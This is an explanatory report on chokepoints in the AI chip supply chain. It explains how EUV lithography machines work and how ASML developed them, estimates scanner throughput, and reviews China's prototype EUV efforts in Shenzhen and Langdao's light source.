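# How fast AI could help a leading power reproduce EUV lithography and other chokepoint technologies

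## What a chokepoint technology is and what it takes to reproduce one

The supply chain for the chips that train and run advanced AI systems spans several countries. American firms design most of the chips, a Taiwanese firm makes most of them, South Korean firms supply most of their memory, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, concluded that no country, including the United States and China, could make leading AI chips from domestic suppliers alone. That was still true in 2026.

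The arrangement gives the supplying countries bargaining power, and some of them already use it. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of their more advanced lithography machines, and the United States bans sales of the fastest memory to China. But a country with much better AI than the countries that supply its chip industry might use it to work out how to make a withheld machine or material at home. Whether the suppliers could still withhold something it needs, and for how long, depends on how long such an effort takes by ordinary means and how much of that time AI could remove.

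A chokepoint technology is a product or process that others need, very few firms can supply, and buyers cannot quickly replace. The firm or country that controls it is its holder. Khan borrows a more formal definition from the political scientists Allan Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding, whose criteria are a small group of foreign suppliers, broad and continuing trade, and low price elasticity of supply and demand. Low elasticity here means that when the price rises, few new sellers enter the market and few buyers go without.

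How soon a refusal to sell hurts the buyer depends on the product. A chip factory, or fab, that can no longer buy new lithography machines can still use the ones it has, but they need spare parts and servicing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* warns that the foreign tools in Chinese fabs would risk degrading and eventually failing if their makers stopped maintaining them. Every new AI processor needs new memory chips, so a ban on memory sales starts to limit production once the buyer's stockpile runs out.

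### How an AI chip is made, and who supplies each step

An AI chip begins as a file in which engineers at a design firm use specialised software to arrange billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Nvidia, an American company, has over 80% of the market for AI processors, according to *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a note from the Japanese bank MUFG. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei are the other large designers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database. Nearly all the design software was American around 2021, according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. Lin also argues that design is hard to monopolise for long, because software and intellectual property move between countries more easily than physical equipment does.

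The design firm sends its file to a mask maker. A chip has many layers, and each patterned layer needs its own photomask, a plate that carries its pattern.

The fab then builds the chip on a disc of silicon, the wafer, one layer at a time. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. A machine called a track coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A scanner, the lithography machine, projects the mask's pattern onto the coating, and the track then develops the coating much like a photograph. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film underneath, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining coating. Polishing tools re-flatten the wafer dozens of times before it is finished.

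For the finest layers, the fab needs a scanner that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML is the world's only supplier (TechInsights, *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*). Japan's Nikon still competes with ASML in the older generation of scanners, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Japanese firms also have a strong position in the steps around the scanner. UBS's *APAC Chemicals* described the market for advanced photoresist in 2023 as dominated by a few Japanese companies, and Patel (2021) put Tokyo Electron's share of tracks for EUV work at 100%.

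Most design firms own no fab. They hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry is usually Taiwan's TSMC, whose share of the business reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

A processor also needs data delivered fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips joined by vertical wires, sits right beside the processor and supplies that data. Only three companies make it in quantity. *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives their current shares from the research firm Counterpoint. In the last step, advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processor and the memory stacks together as one unit and tests the result. The best public figures for packaging tools, and for most fab tools, are the 2024 revenue shares from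 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Step | Main suppliers and shares | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, over 80% | early 2026 | MUFG |
| Design software | United States 96% | about 2021 | Lin |
| Advanced photomasks | Japan 53%, United States 40%, Taiwan 7% | about 2021 | Lin |
| EUV scanners | ASML 100% | 2025 | TechInsights |
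| Lithography tools of all kinds | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
| Deposition tools | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry etching tools | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| Foundry services | TSMC 72.5% | second quarter 2026 | Focus Taiwan |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | second quarter 2026 | 박 |
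| Advanced packaging tools | United States 65%, Japan 15%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |

Revenue shares are a rough guide to where the chokepoints lie, because they combine old and new products and can hide a gap at the top of the range. SMIC, China's largest foundry, took 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). But Samsung is moving to the 2-nanometre generation of chips, while SMIC's most advanced large-scale process is 7-nanometre, several generations older. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips finer than 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the combined 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei.

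A country can also dominate the market for a product that others could make if they had to. In the data Lin used, Japan held 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers. The technology is relatively simple and firms in at least five other countries also make it, so a cut-off would cause minor, temporary disruption.

### Why some suppliers are hard to replace

Market size is part of the reason. Most EUV scanners have gone to three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so a newcomer has very few potential customers and cannot start with small, undemanding ones and work its way up. Meanwhile, the incumbent, ASML, earns the revenue that funds the next generation of machines. TechInsights puts its 2025 revenue at $27.5 billion, in an equipment market of $136.2 billion.

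Development is slow, and ASML's own work on EUV took decades. The machine depends on parts that, like the machine itself, have only one supplier. The German company Zeiss is the only supplier of the mirrors in ASML's EUV scanners. Anyone who wants to copy the scanner also has to reproduce the work of Zeiss and many lesser-known suppliers.

Reproducing a chokepoint tool also takes data from running it in a working fab. The fab sees which wafers fail and tells the toolmaker, who adjusts the tool. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment*, a 2026 market study, names the lack of this feedback loop as the critical barrier for Chinese tools at the advanced end. The loop is hard to start because a fab will not risk expensive wafers on a tool that has not already been proven in production.

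Export controls can break that circle, which is a drawback for the countries that impose them. A fab that cannot buy the foreign tool has a reason to put up with the domestic one and help improve it. CSET reports that China's leading chipmakers use polishing tools from Tianjin-based Hwatsing, and that this helps Hwatsing's research. China's share of the world market for polishing tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. In lithography, under the same pressure, China gained almost no market share between 2019 and 2024. Polishing tools are simpler, which probably explains most of the difference.

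Even ASML, which already has the designs, suppliers and staff, needs years to raise output substantially. In *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, Shilov (October 2026) reported that demand for ASML's machines would probably exceed supply in both 2027 and 2028, and that customers were keen to place orders for 2030. A country starting without these advantages should expect its own expansion to take at least as long.

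The staff matter because much of what they know is not recorded in patents, blueprints or service manuals. This tacit knowledge, which often cannot be written down, includes a feel for which adjustment will correct a drifting machine. After consulting experts, Khan judged a lack of tacit knowledge to be the critical bottleneck for China's chip industry, more than a lack of money, blueprints or foreign products to take apart, but could not tell how long China would need to acquire that knowledge.

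### Five stages and three milestones

Replication means reaching production of comparable quality and volume without the holder's cooperation. The work falls into five stages.

1. Design. Engineers work out what to build, from published research, patents, bought or dismantled examples, and their own calculations.
2. Parts. They buy or make the components and materials, to the precision that the design demands.
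3. Integration and debugging. They put the parts together, find out why the whole does not work, and fix it.
4. Customer qualification. A chipmaker tests the new tool, material or part before accepting it for production.
5. Volume production. The maker turns out many copies, and the customer runs them with high enough yield (the share of chips that work) and little enough downtime to justify the cost.

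The stages overlap, and a failure late in the process can mean repeating an earlier one. An AI system that completed the first stage instantly would save only the time that stage used to take.

Qualification is the stage outsiders most easily overlook, and it can delay even a company that already has the technology. SK hynix leads the HBM market and has made several generations of HBM. In 2026 it had trouble with the data signals in its newest version, HBM4, which delayed its customer's approval and pushed full-scale production into the third quarter, according to a TrendForce analysis cited by 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. New suppliers qualify in small steps. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that Samsung was testing Korean-made mask blanks, the unpatterned plates from which EUV masks are made. Samsung planned to use them on some of its EUV lines and extend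 their use only after checking quality and yield. The supplier, SNS Tech, had built a dedicated plant before it had that approval.

The stages include three milestones, which can be years apart. The first is a prototype, a machine or sample that does its basic job in a laboratory. It comes during the third stage, when much of the debugging remains. The second is the first working chip, which shows that every step has succeeded at least once, though it may be the only good chip on its wafer. The third is economic volume, which comes at the end of the fifth stage, when output is large and cheap enough that the country no longer needs the holder.

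In 2019, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main maker of scanners, was still developing a scanner for 90-nanometre chips, a generation that was already old. Khan found little evidence that SMEE's tools were reliable or commercially viable at scale. By 2024 the company had about 4% of the world market for i-line scanners, which are even older and simpler, according to CSET. Market share lags behind technical progress, so SMEE may be further along in the laboratory than its sales suggest.

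What counts as "economic" also depends on who is paying. A government that cannot buy chips abroad may accept yields that would ruin a private company, and then output depends on how many bad chips it will tolerate. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, Huawei and SMIC make enough processor dies for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI processors if yields are poor and a quarter of their 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips. If half the dies work and half the capacity goes to AI chips, they make enough for more than 6 million. Doubling AI's share of capacity accounts for a factor of two, and better yield, which requires no new machines, accounts for the remaining factor of at least two and a half.

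### What each candidate for the lead lacks

The United States and China are the two plausible leaders in AI, and they lack different parts of the chip supply chain. The United States is strong in chip design, design software, deposition and etching, but it has no maker of EUV scanners and buys most of its HBM from South Korea. Nearly all the capacity for making chips below 10 nanometres is in Asia (Oxford Economics, *Asia Chip Export Index*, 2026). The United States also depends on China for raw materials. According to Rhodium Group, China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 critical strategic materials, including the rare earths used in magnets inside chipmaking tools.

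China has the materials and plenty of electricity, but it has gaps in chip manufacturing. Foreign firms still supply about three quarters of its chipmaking equipment. Yole Group, a market research firm, finds that domestic suppliers have their smallest share in lithography and also lag in inspection, resist processing and ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. China also has no proven mass production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

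U.S. allies have nearly everything the United States lacks for making chips, apart from raw materials. A bloc of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan has almost no gaps in chipmaking itself, and its members would need to replicate ASML's machines only if the bloc broke up. The technologies China lacks come from countries that already refuse to sell it some of them, so its need to replicate them is immediate. Rhodium Group nevertheless considers China the only individual country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across all of AI technology, from minerals to finished devices.

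## How an EUV machine works and how ASML came to build it

An EUV scanner has to make its own light because lamps and lasers cannot produce light of 13.5 nanometres directly. It has to steer that light with mirrors through a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. Very little of the light reaches the wafer. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes a machine of about 180 tonnes with 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. ASML reportedly makes only 15% of it in-house.

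### How the machine makes its light

An EUV machine makes its light from molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator shoots droplets about 25 microns across, roughly a third of the width of a human hair, at 70 metres a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Each tin atom loses up to 13 electrons, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. The charged atoms give off light, much of it at a wavelength close to 13.5 nanometres. The light source repeats this about 50,000 times a second, or 60,000 in the newest commercial versions, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*.

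Each pulse must be timed precisely. The droplets fly 1.4 millimetres apart, and each crosses its own width in about a third of a microsecond, so a pulse that arrives a tenth of a microsecond late lands well off centre. A source running all day has to hit more than four billion droplets.

The German company TRUMPF makes the laser. Its amplifier boosts a weak pulse by a factor of more than 10,000 in five stages, to an average power of over 30 kilowatts. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, developed the light source around the laser, and the Dutch firm VDL makes the vessel.

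Little of the laser's power becomes usable light, and the rest turns into heat and fast-moving tin ions. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online reference work, puts the usable share at around 5%. The figures in heise online's *EUV Lithography* imply only 1.5%, with lasers of up to 40 kilowatts producing 600 watts of EUV light. The two sources probably measure the light at different points. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (Hemminga, 2022), for example, counts all the useful light that the plasma emits on the side facing the laser, but an EUV source cannot collect all of it.

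A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light. It faces the exploding tin, and any tin that settles on it absorbs light, so keeping the mirror clean is as hard as making it. ASML shields the mirror with a curtain of hydrogen, according to van Gerven of the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. Heise online reports that tin splatter was one reason EUV took years to reach production. Flattening the droplets before they explode reduces the splatter, and the chamber is now modular so that engineers can clean it.

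### Mirrors, mask and wafer stage

No single surface reflects EUV light well, so Zeiss makes mirrors from more than 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, with thicknesses chosen so that the faint reflections from successive layers reinforce one another. For light that arrives head-on, each molybdenum-silicon pair must be about half a wavelength thick, just under 7 nanometres. Such a mirror can in theory reflect at most 74% of the light, and van Gerven gives the record as 70.3%.

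These mirrors reflect only a band of light about 2% wide around 13.5 nanometres, according to *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020). This limits the allowable error in the thickness of their layers. If the layer pairs in one mirror were on average 2% too thick, an error of 0.14 nanometres, or less than the width of an atom, that mirror would reflect a different band from the others.

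The shape of the surface has to be just as accurate. Under the Maréchal criterion, a common rule in optics, an image is sharp if errors in the light's path add up to less than a fourteenth of a wavelength, or about 1 nanometre for EUV light. A bump on a mirror changes the path by twice its height, because the light travels to the surface and back. If six mirrors form the image and their errors are independent, each surface can be off by only about 0.2 nanometres on average across its width.

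The mask is also a mirror, topped with a circuit pattern made of a material that absorbs EUV light. VerWey lists two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, as the makers of mask blanks. A flaw in a blank shows up on every chip printed with it. Even a bump 3.4 nanometres high under the mirror layers puts the reflected light half a wavelength out of step with the light around it, so the two cancel out. Lasertec of Japan and KLA of the United States make the tools that search for such bumps.

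The wafer lies on a stage that moves it under the light. Each layer of a chip has to line up with the layers below it, to within about a nanometre for the finest layers. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, writes in ASML's *Financial performance* that a temperature change of one thousandth of a degree may have huge implications. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, so a thousandth of a degree lengthens a 300-millimetre wafer by about 0.8 nanometres. VDL and Berliner Glas, a German firm that ASML owns, supply wafer-handling equipment.

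All of this happens in a vacuum, which has to stay clean because any film on a mirror reduces the light it reflects. SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ran a programme in the 2000s to study how long the optics last and what contaminates them.

### Source power and output

Suppose the light meets eleven reflecting surfaces on its way to the wafer, including the mask, and each reflects 70% of it. The share that reaches the wafer is 0.7^11, or about 2%. Because the losses multiply, small differences in mirror quality have large effects. Mirrors at the theoretical limit of 74% would deliver 3.6% of the light, and mirrors that reflected 65% would deliver only 0.9%. A country whose mirrors reflected five percentage points less light than Zeiss's would need a source more than twice as powerful to get the same amount of light to the wafer.

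The time a scanner needs to expose one wafer follows from a simple formula:

exposure time = dose × area / power at the wafer

The dose is the energy that the photoresist needs per square centimetre. At a dose of 30 millijoules, a 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of 707 square centimetres, needs 21.2 joules. If the source produces 250 watts and 1.5% of that, or 3.75 watts, reaches the wafer, the exposure takes about 5.7 seconds. With another 18 seconds for loading, aligning and moving the wafer, the scanner finishes about 150 wafers an hour.

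Several of these inputs are assumptions. ASML does not disclose how much light reaches the wafer, so the 1.5% figure assumes some losses beyond those at the mirrors. The 18 seconds of handling is also a guess, and the dose varies with the photoresist and the layer.

ASML says its source reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, so the worked example is about 20% too high. The table below extends the example to other power levels. The figure for 2030 comes from Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026).

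| Source power | Date | Exposure time (formula) | Wafers per hour (formula) | Wafers per hour (ASML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W | 2010 | 24 minutes | 2.5 | not given |
| 250 W | 2018 | 5.7 seconds | 152 | 125 |
| 600 W | 2026 | 2.4 seconds | 177 | 220 |
| 1,000 W | planned for 2030 | 1.4 seconds | 185 | 330 |

The example is clearly wrong at higher power. At 220 wafers an hour, ASML's current machine finishes a wafer in 16.4 seconds, less than the 18 seconds the example allows for handling alone. This is partly because ASML also made the mechanics faster. The current model has a new wafer handler and faster stages, according to ASML's *Strategic report*.

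The example may also assume too much light at the wafer. If the dose and the handling time had stayed the same between 2018 and 2026, ASML's two figures would imply that handling takes about 7.5 seconds and that only 0.4% of the light reaches the wafer. An exposure at 250 watts would then take 21 seconds. The real values probably lie between these and the example's.

Doubling the power of a 250-watt source raises output by only 14% under the first set of assumptions but by almost 60% under the second, so it matters to anyone trying to catch up which set is closer to reality. Under either set, halving the dose the photoresist needs shortens the exposure as much as doubling the source's power.

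A country with a weak light source can still print chips, but it needs more scanners for the same output. Under the example's assumptions, a scanner with a 10-watt source processes about 23 wafers an hour, so it would take nearly seven of them to match one with a 250-watt source, and each would need its own full set of mirrors.

### From the first experiments to commercial chips

The history below follows VerWey, except where it cites ASML. In 1981 researchers in the United States began to form images with light of about this wavelength, then called soft X-rays, with the aim of using it in microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, started to apply the idea to chipmaking in 1984. When he presented the first results in 1986, the audience seemed unwilling to believe that anyone had made an image by bending X-rays. In the same year, reviewers for the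 US government panned a similar proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories, arguing that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns, which is far larger than the features on today's chips.

Support came slowly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed a complete system in 1988, and in the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Labs demonstrated one with a laser-plasma source. In 1992 Intel put $200 million into its own research. Researchers adopted the name "extreme ultraviolet" in 1993, partly to distance the technology from an older form of X-ray lithography that had not worked.

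A federally funded programme at the national laboratories began in 1994 but soon lost its funding to budget cuts. Intel provided bridge funding and then, in 1997, formed a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories. In return, the consortium got the use of more than 100 government researchers and the rights to what they invented. Japan and Europe set up consortia a year later.

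ASML joined EUV LLC in 1999, over objections from some US officials. It promised to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, the last American maker of lithography machines, which is why the United States has none today.

EUV LLC wanted a machine ready for use in a fab by 2004. It built a prototype, but a fab-ready machine was still years away when the consortium closed that year. In 2001, ASML had assigned a small group to build its own prototype, and in 2006 it delivered machines to research centres in Belgium and New York State. The New York centre used its machine to make the first EUV test chips in 2008.

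ASML shipped the first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010. It cost $120 million, whereas ASML and Nikon had been quoting $15 million to $20 million in 2001. ASML says its light source produced one watt in 2010. Canon had given up on EUV by 2009, and Nikon gave up in 2011.

By 2012 ASML was short of cash. It raised $6 billion by selling shares to its main customers, with $4 billion from Intel and $1 billion each from Samsung and TSMC. Late that year it offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, which made the light source, because that was the last big technical obstacle. ASML shipped its first production EUV machine in 2013, and the light source reached 250 watts in 2018. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

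### ASML's machines in 2026

ASML's standard model is now the NXE:3800E. A newer series, known as High-NA, prints finer detail. NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus, and it enters the formula for the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

Here k₁ is a factor that depends on the optics and the process. The High-NA machines raise NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest feature 40% smaller for the same k₁. The latest, the EXE:5200B, handles 175 wafers an hour. Intel bought the first one, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025, and ASML expects them to start supporting mass production in 2027.

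ASML makes only a few dozen EUV machines a year. It booked sales of 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines. ASML (2026) said in July that it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and planned to add 30% in 2027, which would bring capacity to about 85. It was also looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML wanted to go beyond those increases.

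The light source is still improving too. In April 2025 ASML ran one at 1,000 watts, using 100,000 droplets a second and three laser pulses for each. ASML sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) reports a projection of an eventual 400 to 500 wafers an hour, with source power no longer the limit. A country that reached 250 watts in the early 2030s would therefore have a usable machine, but with well under half the output of ASML's best.

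### What held EUV up, and what a follower could skip

EUV took 38 years to go from the first imaging experiments to commercial products, and 18 of those came after ASML started on its own prototype. The delay came from missing ideas, a lack of money or demand, and the slow work of building and testing hardware.

Missing ideas probably account for the smallest part, at least after the 1980s. Once Kinoshita and the American laboratories had shown that mirrors could form an image, the basic design existed. Some important ideas came later, when ASML's engineers and their partners found that flattening the droplet gave more light and worked out how to keep the plasma from disturbing the laser. A follower doesn't have to rediscover most of this, because researchers published much of the work in journals, conference papers and patents. It also knows that the approach works, which many specialists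 doubted in 2005. One conference speaker that year predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

A follower also wouldn't have to spend money on the competing technologies that lost. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates for the next generation of lithography. Until 2005 Nikon backed a different candidate, which used electron beams, and that probably contributed to its falling behind.

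A lack of money and demand delayed EUV more. Government support stopped and started, and chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, which cut research budgets across the industry. Intel kept some of the work going, partly by investing $20 million in Cymer. Weak demand was the bigger problem. Chipmakers did not yet need EUV because they kept finding ways to print finer features with DUV scanners, although this took more steps. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. A government that cannot buy EUV machines has reason enough to develop them, and can fund the work whether or not it makes a profit.

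It is hard to say how many years this would save, because the hardware was not ready either. In the mid-2000s, engineers still needed, among other things, a more powerful and longer-lasting source, longer-lasting optics, masks without defects and better photoresist. They had to build a part, run it until something went wrong, and then build a better one. Some of that work cannot go much faster. For example, to find out whether a collector mirror survives a year in a working fab, engineers have to run it for a year, unless they find a reliable way to age it faster.

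The years from 2010 to 2018 come closest to showing how long the hardware work takes by itself. ASML already had a machine that printed wafers and customers who wanted better machines, and from 2012 those customers also helped fund the work. ASML still needed eight years to raise the power of its EUV light source from one watt to 250. Some of that time went into developing new ideas about the plasma, so a follower that copied those ideas could do it faster.

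ASML's more recent projects are a further check on how long development takes, because ASML began them with its suppliers, staff and customers already in place. High-NA machines reuse much of the standard machine, but ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, writes in the company's annual report that releasing the High-NA EXE:5200B in full specification took almost ten years of work. The 1,000-watt source should take about five years to go from demonstration to mass production. An ASML spokesperson told heise online that the scanner also needs changes to withstand the higher power permanently and move the masks faster.

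A government in a hurry might accept a cruder machine sooner, and it could pay several teams to try different designs at once. But projects like these took the world's most experienced company five to ten years, which suggests that a follower should expect building and testing to take at least as long by ordinary means.

A country under export controls also lacks the foreign help that ASML had: research from American national laboratories, billions of dollars from chipmakers, and parts from Zeiss and Trumpf. Until its own mirrors are good enough, even a source as powerful as ASML's would deliver too little light to the wafer.

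## China's attempt to build an EUV machine

In early 2025 a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine. It made EUV light but had not produced a working chip by December 2025, when Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed its existence. Most public information about the machine comes from that investigation, which relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. The Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. According to Asia Times, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attributed the story to Western unease but did not deny that the laboratory exists.

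### The Shenzhen prototype

The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a school bus. The team first tried to match ASML's dimensions and failed, then made the machine many times larger to get more power. Its size hardly matters in a laboratory, but a production version would probably have to be smaller because clean floor space in a fab is expensive.

Huawei coordinates the work, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state research institutes across the country. According to Chinese media reports from March 2025 cited by Asia Times, Harbin Institute of Technology worked on the light source, an optics institute in Changchun on the optics, and SMEE on assembly. Those reports placed the machine at a Huawei test site in Dongguan, next to Shenzhen, so they may describe the same project or a second one.

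Huawei's chip teams often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps them isolated from one another. One of Reuters' sources said the teams don't know what the others are working on. The isolation protects the project's secrecy but probably slows debugging, because many faults in an EUV machine come from how its parts interact.

Little news of the machine has come out since. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it in August 2026 as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV tools were in development but gave no timetable (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). No report of a working chip from the machine seems to have appeared by early December.

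### Recruits and second-hand parts

Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Some are recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, who are attractive recruits because they know the technology and face fewer professional constraints than people still in the industry. One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

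In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to hire chip experts from abroad. Reuters found policy documents that promised recruits help buying a home and a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan, or about $420,000. China officially prohibits dual citizenship, but it gave Chinese passports to some recruits who were foreign nationals and let them keep their old ones.

ASML has few ways to stop this. European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in another country. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

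The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, whose team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters calls Lin ASML's former head of light source technology, while Asia Times says Lin was a scientist in ASML's research division from 2015 to 2021. Lin may have no connection with the Shenzhen laboratory. Asia Times found no public evidence of one, and Lin moved to Beihang University in October 2025.

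The prototype also depends on foreign hardware. It contains parts from older ASML machines, second-hand parts made by ASML's suppliers, and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. (Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.) Intermediary companies sometimes hide who the buyer is, but older ASML lithography equipment was openly on sale at auctions in China as recently as October 2025.

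ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so most of the ASML machines the project can salvage there are presumably DUV scanners, which have no EUV mirrors. Used parts can be enough for one prototype, but building dozens of machines requires a steady supply of identical parts, and spares for years afterwards. Some of the Shenzhen machine's parts come from the companies it is meant to replace, so it is less far along than it looks.

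About 100 recent graduates are working on that problem. They disassemble and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera at each desk films them, and anyone who succeeds gets a bonus. The people who spoke to Reuters described this work as key to China's lithography efforts. It should help the project's engineers learn how the parts fit together, and the film lets others repeat the steps. It helps less with making new parts, because engineers can't tell from a dismantled mirror or bearing how its maker polished it or which tolerances mattered.

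### The mirrors

Project insiders blame the optics for most of the prototype's lag behind ASML's machines. Researchers have struggled to get optics comparable to those made by Zeiss, which takes months to produce each mirror. The Changchun institute got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational in early 2025, but one insider said the optics still needed significant refinement. In March 2025 the institute was advertising "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates, so it was evidently short of people too.

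The institute and its affiliates can also make collector mirrors with the necessary multilayer coating, according to 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度*, a Chinese analysis from November 2026. This is progress, but the collector only gathers light. The mirrors that form the image are much harder to make because their surfaces must be accurate to about 0.2 nanometres. A stronger light source can compensate for mirrors that absorb too much light, but not for mirrors with the wrong shape, which blur the image.

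China's older lithography programme has the same weakness. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, based on a Financial Times investigation, that the programme's flagship DUV scanner uses Zeiss lenses.

### Langdao's light source

Light sources seem to be advancing faster. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV source at an industry fair. Like ASML's source, it fires a laser at tin. Staff at the stand said it was 90% domestic, could be used for test exposures and was three to five years from mass production, according to 上观新闻's *中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*. They did not say whether the 90% refers to the number of parts or their value.

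Langdao's website lists a low-power source with a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous operation (快科技's *重大突破！国产EUV光源样机首秀* (2026)). Nobody has independently confirmed that this is the model Langdao exhibited, or that it performs as listed.

By the formula in the previous section, a scanner with a 15-watt light source would finish about 32 wafers an hour before any downtime, compared with 220 for ASML's current machine. This assumes that 1.5% of the light, or 0.225 watts, reaches the wafer. A wafer that needs 21.2 joules then takes about 94 seconds to expose, plus 18 seconds for handling.

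But this assumes Langdao measures its 15 watts where the light leaves the source and enters the scanner, as makers of lithography sources usually do. Langdao's product page does not give the measurement point, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, didn't know where the company took the measurement.

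Langdao probably measures its 15 watts close to the plasma, unless its conversion rate is well above the 2% it lists. The company says its source converts more than 2% of the laser's power into EUV light, and 2% of 1,000 watts is 20 watts. To deliver 15 of those 20 watts to the scanner, the collector would have to catch all the light and reflect 75% of it. Even a perfect molybdenum-silicon mirror reflects only about 74%, and no collector catches all the light.

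In that case, much less light would reach the scanner. ASML's source appears to turn about 5% of its laser power into usable light at the plasma and deliver about 1.5% to the scanner, so roughly 30% of the light gets through. With the same losses, Langdao's 15 watts would fall to 4.5. The table shows the resulting output under the two sets of assumptions from the previous section. One set fits ASML's 2018 machine fairly well, and the other, which is harsher, fits both its 2018 and 2026 figures.

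| Power entering the scanner | Wafers per hour if 1.5% reaches the wafer and handling takes 18 seconds | Wafers per hour if 0.4% reaches the wafer and handling takes 7.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 W | 32 | 10 |
| 4.5 W | 11 | 3 |

It would therefore take between 7 and 70 scanners with this source to match one of ASML's. The source also falls short on running time. A hundred hours is just over four days, and a fab needs a source that runs for most of the year. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main engineering challenges.

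At the same efficiency, a 250-watt source would need a laser of about 17 kilowatts if Langdao's 15 watts is the power entering the scanner, or about 56 kilowatts if it is the power the plasma emits. Either laser would vaporise far more tin next to the collector. Langdao lists a separate high-power series but has so far completed only a proof of principle.

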